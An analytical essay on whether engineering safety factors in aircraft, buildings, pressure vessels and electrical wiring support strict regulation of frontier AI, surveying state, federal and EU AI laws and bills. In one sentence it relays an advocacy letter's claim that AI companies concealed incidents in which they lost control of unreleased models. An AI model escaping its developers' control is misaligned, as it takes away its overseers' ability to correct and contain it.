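# Engineering Safety Margins as an Argument for Strict AI Regulation

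## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

The safety-margin argument for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) draws an analogy with established engineering, and it usually goes like this. Engineers build bridges to carry more traffic than they expect, wings to take more force than a normal flight produces, and household wiring to carry more current than the circuit breaker lets through. They leave this room for error even though they understand steel and copper very well. Nobody understands AI systems nearly as well, and a bad enough failure could hurt far more people than a bridge collapse. So AI developers should leave at least as much room for error, and governments should require them to do so.

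A safety margin is a deliberate gap between what people expect or permit and the point at which harm begins. Leaving for the station fifteen minutes early is a safety margin. Engineers often set the gap with a factor of safety, which is the load at which something fails, or that it must be shown to hold, divided by the load they expect it to carry. A shelf that breaks under 60 kilograms of books and normally holds 20 has a factor of safety of 3. Redundancy means providing more than one component or system for a function, so that one failure doesn't stop it. A bicycle, for example, has two brakes. The second brake doesn't make the first stronger, so someone who cites both thick beams and backup systems is citing two practices that guard against different problems.

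### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Engineers require more strength than they expect to need.
2. They do so because they are uncertain and because failure would be grave.
3. AI is at least as uncertain, and its failure at least as grave.
4. So AI should face rules at least as strict.

Step 1 is true, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be. The usual safety factor for aircraft structures is only 1.5, even though a broken wing can kill everyone on board, so grave consequences don't always lead to a wide margin.

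The argument depends mostly on step 2, because it gives the reason for using safety margins, and that reason has to apply to AI too. "Uncertain" covers at least two situations here. A bridge designer may not know how hard the wind will blow in the worst storm of the next century, but there are weather records, a range of plausible values and something to multiply. The designer may also not know that wind can make this particular deck twist itself apart, and then there is no quantity to multiply, because the designer hasn't thought of the danger. If margins mostly deal with uncertainty about known quantities, then pointing out that AI is *very* uncertain doesn't yet help the argument and might even hurt it.

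Step 3 makes two comparisons, and advocates usually make them about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest model behind a chatbot like ChatGPT. Legislators need something they can measure, so New York's law, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AI is also a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy for purposes its makers do not choose. The standard example is electricity, which runs both toasters and hospital ventilators. A fault in a widely used model could show up in many places at once, which makes the gravity half of step 3 easier to defend. But because a bridge has only one job, this range of uses also makes AI harder to compare with a bridge.

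Step 4 moves from how engineers design things to what the law should require. Many good engineering practices aren't required by statute, so the argument needs another premise to justify that move.

### Three conclusions

People who use the analogy may be claiming that AI needs some margin, that the margin should be large, or that the state should enforce it before release. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

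The claim that AI needs some safety margin is modest enough that someone who opposes every AI bill now before Congress could accept it. It assumes that there is a point at which harm begins, and that developers can locate that point well enough to stay short of it.

To show that the margin should be large, an advocate also needs to know roughly how far off the developers' expectations might be, how bad the result would be, and what burdens the extra margin would impose. Extra metal in a wing, for example, makes a plane burn more fuel on every flight. The principle of proportionality holds that a rule should suit its aim, be no more burdensome than needed, and have benefits that justify its burdens. A low speed limit outside a school is proportionate. Closing the road to all cars would protect the children even better, but few towns do it. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier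 AI, the California Legislature applies a version of this principle when it finds that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." The limit to "foreseeable" risks is a difficulty for any argument that rests on risks nobody can foresee.

The claim that the state should enforce safety margins before release needs the most support. An advocate has to show that developers left alone would keep too little margin, that a regulator could judge before release whether the margin is adequate, and that the delay would do less harm than it prevents. None of these is a fact about engineering. Nobody proposes a law requiring travelers to leave early for the station, because a traveler who leaves too late is the one who misses the train. Elevators are different because passengers can't inspect the cable and the owner saves money by skimping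 on it.

Advocates try to fill this gap, mostly with claims about companies. Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that AI companies had released products that endanger users and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If they are right, that supports enforcement whether or not AI resembles a bridge.

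The analogy can also support much milder proposals. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) sets out Google's proposal for frontier models, in which an independent, industry-backed organization under federal oversight would set safety standards and verify audits that companies undergo voluntarily. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described this as similar to how "other critical sectors" work. So an appeal to other industries doesn't settle how strict a rule should be, because the answer depends on which industry, and which of its practices, one picks.

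### Who has made the argument

The best-known complaint on this theme comes from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and concerns researchers more than governments. In a Twitter post of March 14, 2021, reproduced in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Achiam wrote that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough to "get there," and that finding hazards, ranking them and making the analysis legible had to become normal. Achiam identified with the "x-risk people," who worry about existential risk, the chance that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably final, but thought most of them would disagree about prevention. Achiam called their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made.

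Achiam was more specific a year later, in a 2022 post that pictured hundreds of pages of specification, setting out how the system should behave in each area of application and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), quotes the post in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes is one of the people Achiam was criticizing, and he thinks such a document would not help with AGI.

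Achiam's "wholesale" was probably too strong in 2021, and it is certainly too strong now. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Mazeika, 2022) bases its guide to existential risk partly on hazard analysis and systems safety, the disciplines that Achiam said the field was ignoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is about as pessimistic about AI as any organization, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). In it, an engineer from oil refining and chemicals applies probabilistic risk assessment to AI, weighing how likely each failure is against how much damage it would do. In any case, Achiam's complaint supports only part of the argument for regulation. It gives AI researchers a reason to borrow methods, but the 2021 post doesn't address whether a regulator should compel them to.

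Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses the analogy to argue for state enforcement. He debated the policy writer Dean Ball on whether to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. One summary of his case, *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, begins by observing that drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and even restaurants must meet safety standards before they reach the public. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) had conceded a difficulty with this in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, noting that rules for food, drugs, cars and airlines typically came after something had gone wrong. They said that with AI many people would prefer not to wait.

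Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue from results instead. They say that flying and medicine became safer under strict rules and that both industries kept innovating. They also claim that no field with major public implications has flourished without a regulatory framework, which is hard to reconcile with the history of consumer software. An earlier article, the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, borrows different practices from aviation: licenses for the people who build and operate AI, standard checklists, and a confidential database of mistakes. These might be good ideas, but none is a margin like a wing's spare strength, so evidence about factors of safety isn't relevant to them.

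### What "strict" means

AI rules can be ranked by how strict they are. The least strict is disclosure, where the developer publishes how it assesses and handles risk. Next is incident reporting, where the developer must also tell an authority when something goes wrong. Independent audit is stricter still, because an outsider checks the developer's conduct. The strictest is pre-market approval, where nobody may sell or use the product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. A restaurant can be subject to all four if it has to list allergens on its menu, report food poisoning, undergo inspection and get a license to open.

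Several proposals in Congress fall just short of the strictest kind of regulation, which requires government approval before a model is released. They would let the government block a release, but a developer could go ahead unless an official intervened.

Here is where the main laws and bills stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Highest rung | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
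| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Incident reporting | Developer publishes a transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reporting | Large developer files a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 | Independent audit | Developer publishes a transparency report |
| EU AI Act | In force; duties arrive in stages | Close to approval for some uses; incident reporting for the most capable models | Provider of a high-risk system completes a conformity assessment |
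| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Power to block | Independent organizations evaluate the model |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Power to block, plus binding standards | Government evaluators test the model |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Pre-market approval | Regulator must approve the model |

California's law, SB 53, is the mildest of these. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. A California Legislature analysis said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

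New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Davis Polk writes that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, while large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, so filing it is closer to registration than to safety approval.

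Illinois went further. On July 6, 2026, the governor signed SB 315, the first US law to require audits of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must commission an annual *compliance* audit. The auditor checks whether the company did what the act requires, which includes having a framework for catastrophic risk that the developer itself writes. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

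All three state laws let the company decide how much margin is enough. Aviation regulators instead set a numerical margin in the rule, and the manufacturer shows that the aircraft meets it.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to classify because it treats uses and models differently. It puts stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, health care and education, as Eguiluz and colleagues describe. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the act's requirements. This resembles approval, except that providers assess their own systems in most categories. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need a regulator's permission to release them. A tool that sorts job applications can therefore face heavier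 checks before sale than the frontier model it runs on.

Congress has passed no comparable law. President Trump reached an accord with AI companies in the fall of 2026, but Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

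*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require a license for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, released as a draft the day before, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to standards set by the government. It would also let officials cap how fast a developer's models gain capability, which is the closest any of the bills comes to an engineer's load limit. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers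 to halt a model would start almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three, even though MONITOR sits higher on the ladder. Both judgments can be right, because the ladder measures how far the state steps in before release, not how much safety it demands. A license that every applicant gets is weaker than a demanding standard backed by the power to block release. The bills illustrate the difference between a large margin and an enforced one.

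In September, lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that goes further than any rung of the ladder. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Engineering margins give little direct support to a permanent ban, because a factor of safety is a condition for building something.

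### The test

The analogy holds if AI has the features that make safety margins work in engineering. Being dangerous and poorly understood isn't enough on its own. A large asteroid impact, for example, would be grave and its date is uncertain, but nobody has a factor of safety for it.

Byrnes gives a useful first list of what those features might be. In high-reliability engineering, the people building a device know exactly what it should do in every situation they care about, and they know the conditions it will meet, such as temperatures, vibration and deliberate attack. They have models that connect the tolerances of individual parts to the performance of the whole, and they compare test measurements with those models to find anything they missed. The need for margins and redundancy usually follows from the models, which include how likely each part is to fail and what happens if it does.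 On this account, engineers derive the margin from their understanding of the device, whereas many advocates ask for a margin because that understanding is missing.

The test has to be applied to one practice and one conclusion at a time. AI might lack anything like a measurable breaking load and still allow useful redundancy. Or it might have the right features for a modest safety margin, but no regulator able to check a large one. If the analogy fails in one of these cases, a strict rule there loses one supporting argument. The argument from company conduct, which Jacobs and the signers of the September letter rely on, would not be affected.

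## How does a safety factor work, and why is an aircraft's only 1.5?

As a formula, the factor of safety is

*n* = capacity / expected load

Engineers often restate it as a *margin of safety*, which counts only the spare part:

margin of safety = *n* − 1

The bookshelf with a factor of 3 therefore has a margin of safety of 2, which means it could hold twice its normal load on top of its normal load.

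Aerospace engineers use "margin of safety" differently, which is a common source of confusion. As Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, explain, NASA and the aircraft industry first multiply the expected load by the required factor, then count only the strength beyond that:

margin of safety (aerospace) = capacity / (required factor × expected load) − 1

A wing that breaks at exactly 1.5 times its greatest expected load has a margin of 0.5 by the definition in many mechanical engineering textbooks and 0 by NASA's. So when an aircraft maker reports "no margin" on a part, the part may still be able to carry 50% more than its greatest expected load.

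### What the 1.5 multiplies

The US strength rules for large airliners are in part 25 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Section 25.301 defines limit loads as "the maximum loads to be expected in service" and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety. Section 25.303 sets that factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The wording dates from 1970 and was the same in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 25.303* (2023). Under section 25.305, the structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, though it may bend permanently.

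Suppose an airliner weighs 200 tonnes. In level flight its wings hold up about 200 tonnes, a load engineers write as 1 g. A gust or a sharp pull-up increases the load. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (Sieker, 2012) gives the limit for large aircraft as 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. The limit load for this airliner is therefore 500 tonnes, and the ultimate load is 1.5 times that, which is 750 tonnes, or 3.75 g.

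Ordinary flights don't come close to either figure. *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*, a Seattle Times report carried by The Columbian, puts the maximum in normal flight at 1.3 g, which would be 260 tonnes here. Measured against that load, the wing's factor of safety is almost 2.9. Much of an airliner's safety margin comes from the choice of limit load, before the factor of 1.5 is applied.

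Countries have divided the caution differently between the limit load and the factor of safety. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) compares American rules for very heavy aircraft with the German rules in force until 1945. Germany applied a factor of 1.8 to a limit load of 2.0 g, while America applied a factor of 1.5 to a limit load of 2.5 g. An American wing therefore had to hold 3.75 g and a German one only 3.6 g, even though the American factor was smaller. Anyone who proposes an engineering factor of safety for another technology also has to say what load it multiplies.

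### Where the number came from

The US Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Nobody derived the number from a theory of how wings fail. Early proposals were mostly higher. Ebner reports a French suggestion of 1.8 to 2.0 in 1911 and a German one of 3 in 1912. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, write that the factor was nominally 2.0 in the 1920s, when designers couldn't yet predict the loads on wings and tails accurately.

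Its main reason was that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely. In a slide deck, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, Modlin and Zipay (2014) add that the number "could not be substantiated statistically at the time." Ebner mentions flight measurements that are consistent with it. American tests in the early 1920s recorded about 8 g as a fighter pulled out of a dive, and designers then had to make fighters withstand 12 g, 1.5 times as much.

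The factor of 1.5 doesn't seem to have come from the properties of aluminum, although Raju and colleagues say it did. They write that 17ST, the common aluminum alloy of the early 1930s, broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently, so an aircraft that didn't deform permanently at limit load would hold 1.5 times that load anyway. Zipay and colleagues reject this explanation. They reproduce a 1940 table of aircraft materials in which the ratio is 1.72 for plain 17ST sheet and ranges from 1.25 to 1.85 for other materials. A later alloy, 24ST, comes close at 1.55, but the Air Corps had adopted the factor for tails before it began using that alloy.

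The Air Corps took its number largely from experience, whereas in Byrnes's account engineers derive a margin from detailed models of the device. This somewhat supports people who want AI rules soon, because a government set a binding margin before anyone could justify it statistically. But the Air Corps also had a fleet of similar machines whose strength it could estimate and whose safety record it could observe.

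### When the load goes over the limit

Airliners sometimes meet loads above the limit. Zipay and colleagues list seven that broke up in flight, most of them in or near storms. In 1966, a Boeing 707 over Gotemba, Japan, met a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit." In 1981, a tornado near Rotterdam destroyed a Fokker F28, killing all 17 people on board. The deadliest case was in 1991, when a thrust reverser, which is supposed to slow a plane after landing, deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand. The plane disintegrated, killing 223 people.

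Other aircraft went over the limit and survived. In 1963 turbulence put a DC-8 into a dive that tore off an engine, and the crew recovered at 5,000 feet. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, rolled over twice, and landed in Detroit with serious structural damage and all 89 people alive. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and people on board felt as much as 5 g.

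That last figure is well above 3.75 g. The 747 probably withstood it because it had burned most of its fuel crossing the Pacific, and a lighter aircraft puts less load on its wings at the same g. The crew may have survived partly because of the factor of safety and partly because the engine failed late in the flight.

Spacecraft have also exceeded their limits, even though engineers control launch conditions more tightly than those of an airline flight. On the first space shuttle mission, the pressure wave from booster ignition shook the orbiter at an unexpected frequency and buckled a strut. NASA replaced the strut and used water to suppress the sound on later launches.

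These cases are good evidence that aircraft sometimes use their spare strength, but weak evidence for a factor of 1.5 in particular. Zipay and colleagues don't estimate the load on each aircraft, so their list can't show which of the survivors would have broken up with a factor of 1.4, or which of the lost aircraft would have survived with 1.7.

### Breaking wings on purpose

To check that an airliner meets the requirement, manufacturers usually put a complete airframe in a rig and pull on it. They may rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure where it has proved reliable. In 1995, Boeing pulled on the first 777 until its wings broke at 154% of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. By the aerospace definition, that is a margin of safety of less than 3%. This was an excellent result for Boeing, because a wing that broke at 200% would have carried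 a lot of unnecessary metal for the aircraft's whole life.

In February 2006, Airbus's A380 test wing broke just below the 1.5 target, at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, with the wing bent 7.4 meters, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*. Alain Garcia, the company's head of engineering, said its calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load," because Airbus had been trying to save weight. He thought production aircraft would need "essentially no modifications."

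Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that Airbus was reinforcing wings already on the production line while it worked on a longer-term redesign. The fix for wings already built added 30 kilograms, more than half of it in reinforcing strips and the rest in bolts, according to a Flight International article reposted in *A380 modification because of the test results*. The A380 weighs over 500 tonnes at takeoff.

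An Airbus engineer told Kingsley-Jones that the regulator, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had reviewed the company's findings and "approved our approach," with formal approval of the changes to follow at certification later that year. Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told Flight International that the wing test would not be repeated. EASA certified the aircraft in December 2006. It kept the 1.5 requirement but accepted a different proof, in which Airbus used the failed test to correct its computer model and then used the model to show that the reinforced wing was strong enough.

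Boeing had a similar near miss with the 777X in September 2019, in front of six FAA observers. At 1.48 times limit load, the aluminum skin under the fuselage buckled and the pressurized cabin burst open. According to the Columbian article, regulators were expected to accept analysis and local reinforcement instead of a second test. The 777X still had no certificate in late November 2026, when Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay.

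A wing can also fail from fatigue, in which many ordinary loads slowly grow a crack. Manufacturers test for this failure mode separately from snapping under one huge load. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* reports that the company put the 777 through 120,000 simulated flights, three times its design lifetime. The most heavily used 777 in service has made about 43,000 flights. So the same aircraft has a safety factor of 1.5 on strength and 3 on lifetime.

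### Why other structures get more

Aircraft and spacecraft have some of the lowest factors in engineering. These are typical US values:

| Structure | Factor of safety | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft, tested metal parts | 1.4 | Ultimate load and limit load |
| Airliner | 1.5 | Ultimate load and limit load |
| Steel beam in a building | 1.67 | Load at which the steel yields and load the building code specifies |
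| Spacecraft, untested parts | Often 2 to 3 | Ultimate load and limit load |
| Ordinary pressure vessel | 3.5 | Tensile strength of the metal and stress at design pressure |
| Wire-rope lifting sling | 5 | Breaking strength and rated load |
| Passenger elevator ropes | About 8 to 12 | Breaking strength and rated load |

The table makes the differences look bigger than they are, because the factors don't all measure the same thing. A pressure vessel's 3.5 is a factor against the metal tearing. An ordinary vessel's factor against permanent stretching, which happens first, is about 1.5. The equivalent figure for an aircraft is 1.0, since it only has to avoid harmful permanent bending up to limit load. The vessel is still the more cautious design, but by less than comparing 3.5 with 1.5 suggests.

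Weight explains much of the remaining difference. A lifting sling can weigh twice as much as necessary without causing much trouble, but an aircraft burns fuel to carry every extra kilogram. Zipay and colleagues use a rule of thumb from aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604. By that rule, cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% of structural weight, and cutting it to 1.25 saves 10.5%. They consider these savings too small to justify the added risk. The same formula implies that raising the factor to 3 would make the structure about 50% heavier, although this extends the rule far beyond the aircraft it was based on.

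Engineers also know more about the loads on an aircraft. Airlines work out its weight before takeoff, pilots have speed limits, and mechanics inspect the structure after a suspected overload. A person using a sling may guess the weight of a crate, jerk the crate off the ground, and leave the sling out in the rain. Elevator ropes wear as they bend over pulleys thousands of times. With a high safety factor, a worn rope still has plenty of strength until an inspector notices the damage.

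Engineers may also use a higher factor when a structure has had less testing. Skylab, the first American space station, had a factor of 3.0 for its untested launch shroud. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6 for untested structures, and the International Space Station program allowed 2.0 for some of them. ECSS (2019), the European standard for spacecraft structures, ties the choice of factor to how a program designs and tests its hardware. This is probably the closest engineering comes to the reasoning of advocates of strict AI regulation, who ask for a larger margin because there is less evidence. But Zipay and colleagues consider it unacceptable to use a factor of 2.0 as a reason to skip testing, because a high factor can't make up for a mistake about how the structure carries its load.

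Engineers can accept a smaller safety factor if they add other protections, as NASA did when it moved to 1.4. The number came from a study of a booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and NASA later accepted it across its programs, mainly to save weight. To reduce the chance of exceeding limit load, engineers updated the flight software on launch day, restricted how the vehicle could fly during reentry, and used flight measurements to check their structural models.

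When NASA wrote an agency-wide standard in the 1990s, engineers from the crewed and robotic programs agreed on the same minimum safety factor of 1.4. They saw no need for a lower number for robotic spacecraft, even though nobody dies if one breaks, because going below 1.4 saved too little weight to justify the extra risk. The choice of factor depends on both how serious a failure would be and what must be given up to avoid it.

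### Factors that came down

The US safety factor for pressure vessels fell during the twentieth century. The first boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), adopted in 1914 after decades of explosions, used a factor of 5 on tensile strength. ASME lowered it to 4 during the Second World War to save steel, made 4 the normal factor around 1950, and lowered it again to 3.5 in 1999. Where pressure alone determines a vessel's wall thickness, going from 5 to 3.5 removes about 30% of the metal.

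By then manufacturers had better steel and better welds, could X-ray the joints, and could calculate stresses more accurately. ASME also has an alternative set of rules that lets manufacturers use a factor of only 2.4, and therefore less steel, if they do more analysis and inspection.

Britain did something similar with reinforcing steel, the bars inside concrete. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) reports that the British factor was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, because the war had made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for parts that bend and 1.8 for parts under a straight pull. After the war, engineers judged the lower factors reasonable, and the standard became 1.7 for both instead of returning to 2.0.

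A large safety factor may not reflect a decision to be careful. Teichgräber notes that the stone in ancient Greek temples carries a tenth to a hundredth of the stress that would crush it. The builders had to make sure the shape would stay up, and the strength of the stone hardly mattered.

Engineers add margin where it has few drawbacks or where they know little, and they remove it when testing, inspection or experience gives them a reason to. Advocates of strict AI regulation can fairly cite this practice to support starting with a wide margin. The same practice would also require regulators to consider the margin's drawbacks from the start and to narrow it as evidence comes in.

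### The same factor can hide very different risks

A factor of safety doesn't measure how likely a failure is. Suppose a company makes steel rods with an average strength of 150, in any unit of force, and the loads on them average 100, so the factor of safety is 1.5. But strength varies from rod to rod, and the loads vary too. Suppose both follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of the values lie within 15 of the average.

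A rod breaks when its load exceeds its strength. On average, strength exceeds load by 50, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(15² + 15²), or about 21.2. A rod therefore breaks if the difference falls more than 50 / 21.2 = 2.36 standard deviations below its average. On a bell curve, the chance of that is about 0.9%.

Now suppose the company controls its steel better and its customers control their loads better, so both standard deviations are 5. The averages and the factor of safety haven't changed. The standard deviation of the difference is now about 7.07, so a break requires the difference to fall at least 7.07 standard deviations below its average. The chance of that is about one in a trillion, roughly ten billion times smaller than before.

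The "one in a trillion" figure isn't reliable, because it assumes that the bell curve still holds where no one has data and that the rods can't fail in some way the calculation leaves out. The comparison still shows that the spread of the values can matter more than the factor of safety. With an average strength of 200 and standard deviations of 30, for example, the factor would be 2, but the chance of failure would be back at 0.9%.

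Modern building codes start from the probability and work back to the factors. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes the method. The number of standard deviations in the example, 2.36 or 7.07, is called the reliability index, β. In general,

β = −Φ⁻¹(*P*)

where *P* is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards for buildings and bridges, set a usual target of β = 3.8 over a 50-year working life. That is a failure probability of a little under 1 in 10,000. The target rises to 4.3 where the consequences of failure are high and falls to 3.3 where they are low.

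To reach 3.8 in the first version of the example, the company would need rods with an average strength of about 181, a factor of safety of 1.81. In the second version it would need only 127, a factor of 1.27. This supports the advocates' premise that greater uncertainty calls for a bigger margin. But to choose the size of the margin, they would need to know roughly how far strength and load can stray from their averages.

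Doing a probability calculation for every beam would be tedious, and Teichgräber writes that engineers in the 1960s considered the full method too complicated for practice. Most codes therefore use *partial factors*, which are separate factors for loads and for materials. Code writers do the probability calculations once, so designers only have to multiply and divide.

The rods show how this works. A simple version of the method finds a *design value* for each quantity, which is a deliberately pessimistic value:

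design value = average × (1 ± α × β × *V*)

*V* is the standard deviation divided by the average, and α reflects how much of the total uncertainty comes from that quantity. The sign is plus for loads and minus for strengths. Load and strength both have a standard deviation of 15, so they contribute equally to the uncertainty, and α is about 0.71 for each. The design load is then 100 × (1 + 0.71 × 3.8 × 0.15), or about 140, so the partial factor for load is 1.4.

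For strength, codes usually start from a *characteristic* value, which about 95% of the rods exceed. If the average strength is 181, the characteristic strength is about 156. Dividing that by a partial factor of 1.11 gives 140, which just matches the design load. If the standard deviations were 5, the partial factors would be only about 1.13 for load and 1.05 for strength.

Partial factors let a code apply larger margins to the less certain quantities in a building's design. The Eurocodes normally multiply a structure's own weight by 1.35 and variable loads such as crowds and snow by 1.5, because designers can calculate the weight of a concrete floor more accurately than the number of people who will stand on it. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and the strength of reinforcing steel by only 1.15, since steel from a mill varies less than concrete poured on a building site. Teichgräber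 points out that, because the factors are so simple, a code reaches its safety target only on average, and some structures end up safer than others.

That leaves the choice of target. Vrouwenvelder sets out the economic answer, which is to minimize

total cost = cost of building + (probability of failure × cost of failure)

Suppose a rod's failure would cost $1 billion. If the chance of failure is 0.9%, the expected loss is about $9 million, so stronger rods would be worth a great deal of money. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent, and almost any further strengthening would waste money. When lives are at stake, Vrouwenvelder includes a value for them in the cost of failure, and notes that law or ethics may also cap the yearly risk to people regardless of cost.

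The Eurocodes don't fully follow this reasoning. Their targets rise with the consequences of failure but don't depend on the cost of extra safety, although Vrouwenvelder says the theory requires them to. The codes also don't indicate whether economics or human safety determined the usual target of 3.8. Vrouwenvelder concludes that this is "still an unsolved problem" for the people who write the codes.

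## How are margins set in electrical safety?

Electrical engineers use several kinds of safety margin, each with its own unit: amperes for wires, milliamperes for people, volts for insulation and megawatts for power grids. They have no single standard safety factor like the 1.5 used in aircraft design.

### Wires and breakers

Current heats a wire, and too much heat can damage the insulation and start a fire. A wire's *ampacity* is the largest current it can carry continuously without exceeding its temperature rating. A circuit breaker cuts the power if too much current flows for too long.

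Most US states base their wiring rules on the National Fire Protection Association's National Electrical Code. Under the code, a breaker's rating normally can't exceed the ampacity of the wire it protects, which is the current the wire can carry continuously without overheating. Jaspector, a building inspection site, lists an ampacity of 15 amperes for 14-gauge copper wire in the most common type of household cable, at a wire temperature of 60°C, so that wire goes with a 15-ampere breaker.

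The code adds a margin for continuous loads, which EEPower, an engineering site, defines as loads that run for three hours or more. The wire and the breaker must both satisfy

minimum rating = noncontinuous load + 1.25 × continuous load

A 15-ampere circuit can therefore supply a continuous load of 12 amperes, because 12 × 1.25 = 15. Shop lighting counts as a continuous load, but a toaster doesn't. The heat a wire gives off rises with the square of the current, so a wire carrying 12 amperes produces 64% as much heat as it would at 15.

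This continuous load has a factor of safety of 1.25 against the wire's ampacity of 15 amperes. The temperature rating provides more margin. The insulation in modern household cable can withstand 90°C, and the code's tables give 14-gauge copper an ampacity of 25 amperes at that temperature, but electricians still have to use the 60°C figure for this cable. Measured against 25 amperes, the factor is about 2.1. Much of the margin therefore comes from using the lower temperature rating before applying the factor of 1.25, just as much of an airliner's margin comes from the choice of limit load.

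The circuit needs spare capacity because breakers are imprecise. An ordinary 15-ampere breaker may let about 20 amperes through for up to an hour before it trips. Advocates of strict AI regulation often point out that household wiring can carry more current than the breaker lets through, but this is mainly because of the wiring's temperature rating.

Schneider Electric's *NEC Information of Note* quotes the code's exception to the 125% rule, which drops the extra 25% for equipment listed for operation at 100% of its rating. Ordinary breakers heat up inside a closed panel when they run at full load for hours. If a manufacturer proves that its equipment can handle this heat, the equipment can be used at its full rating, a trade-off much like the one for pressure vessels.

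### How much current a person can take

A breaker protects the wiring but does little to protect a person who touches it. Fish and Geddes (2009), in *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*, note that it takes a thousand times more current to trip a 20-ampere breaker than to stop someone's breathing.

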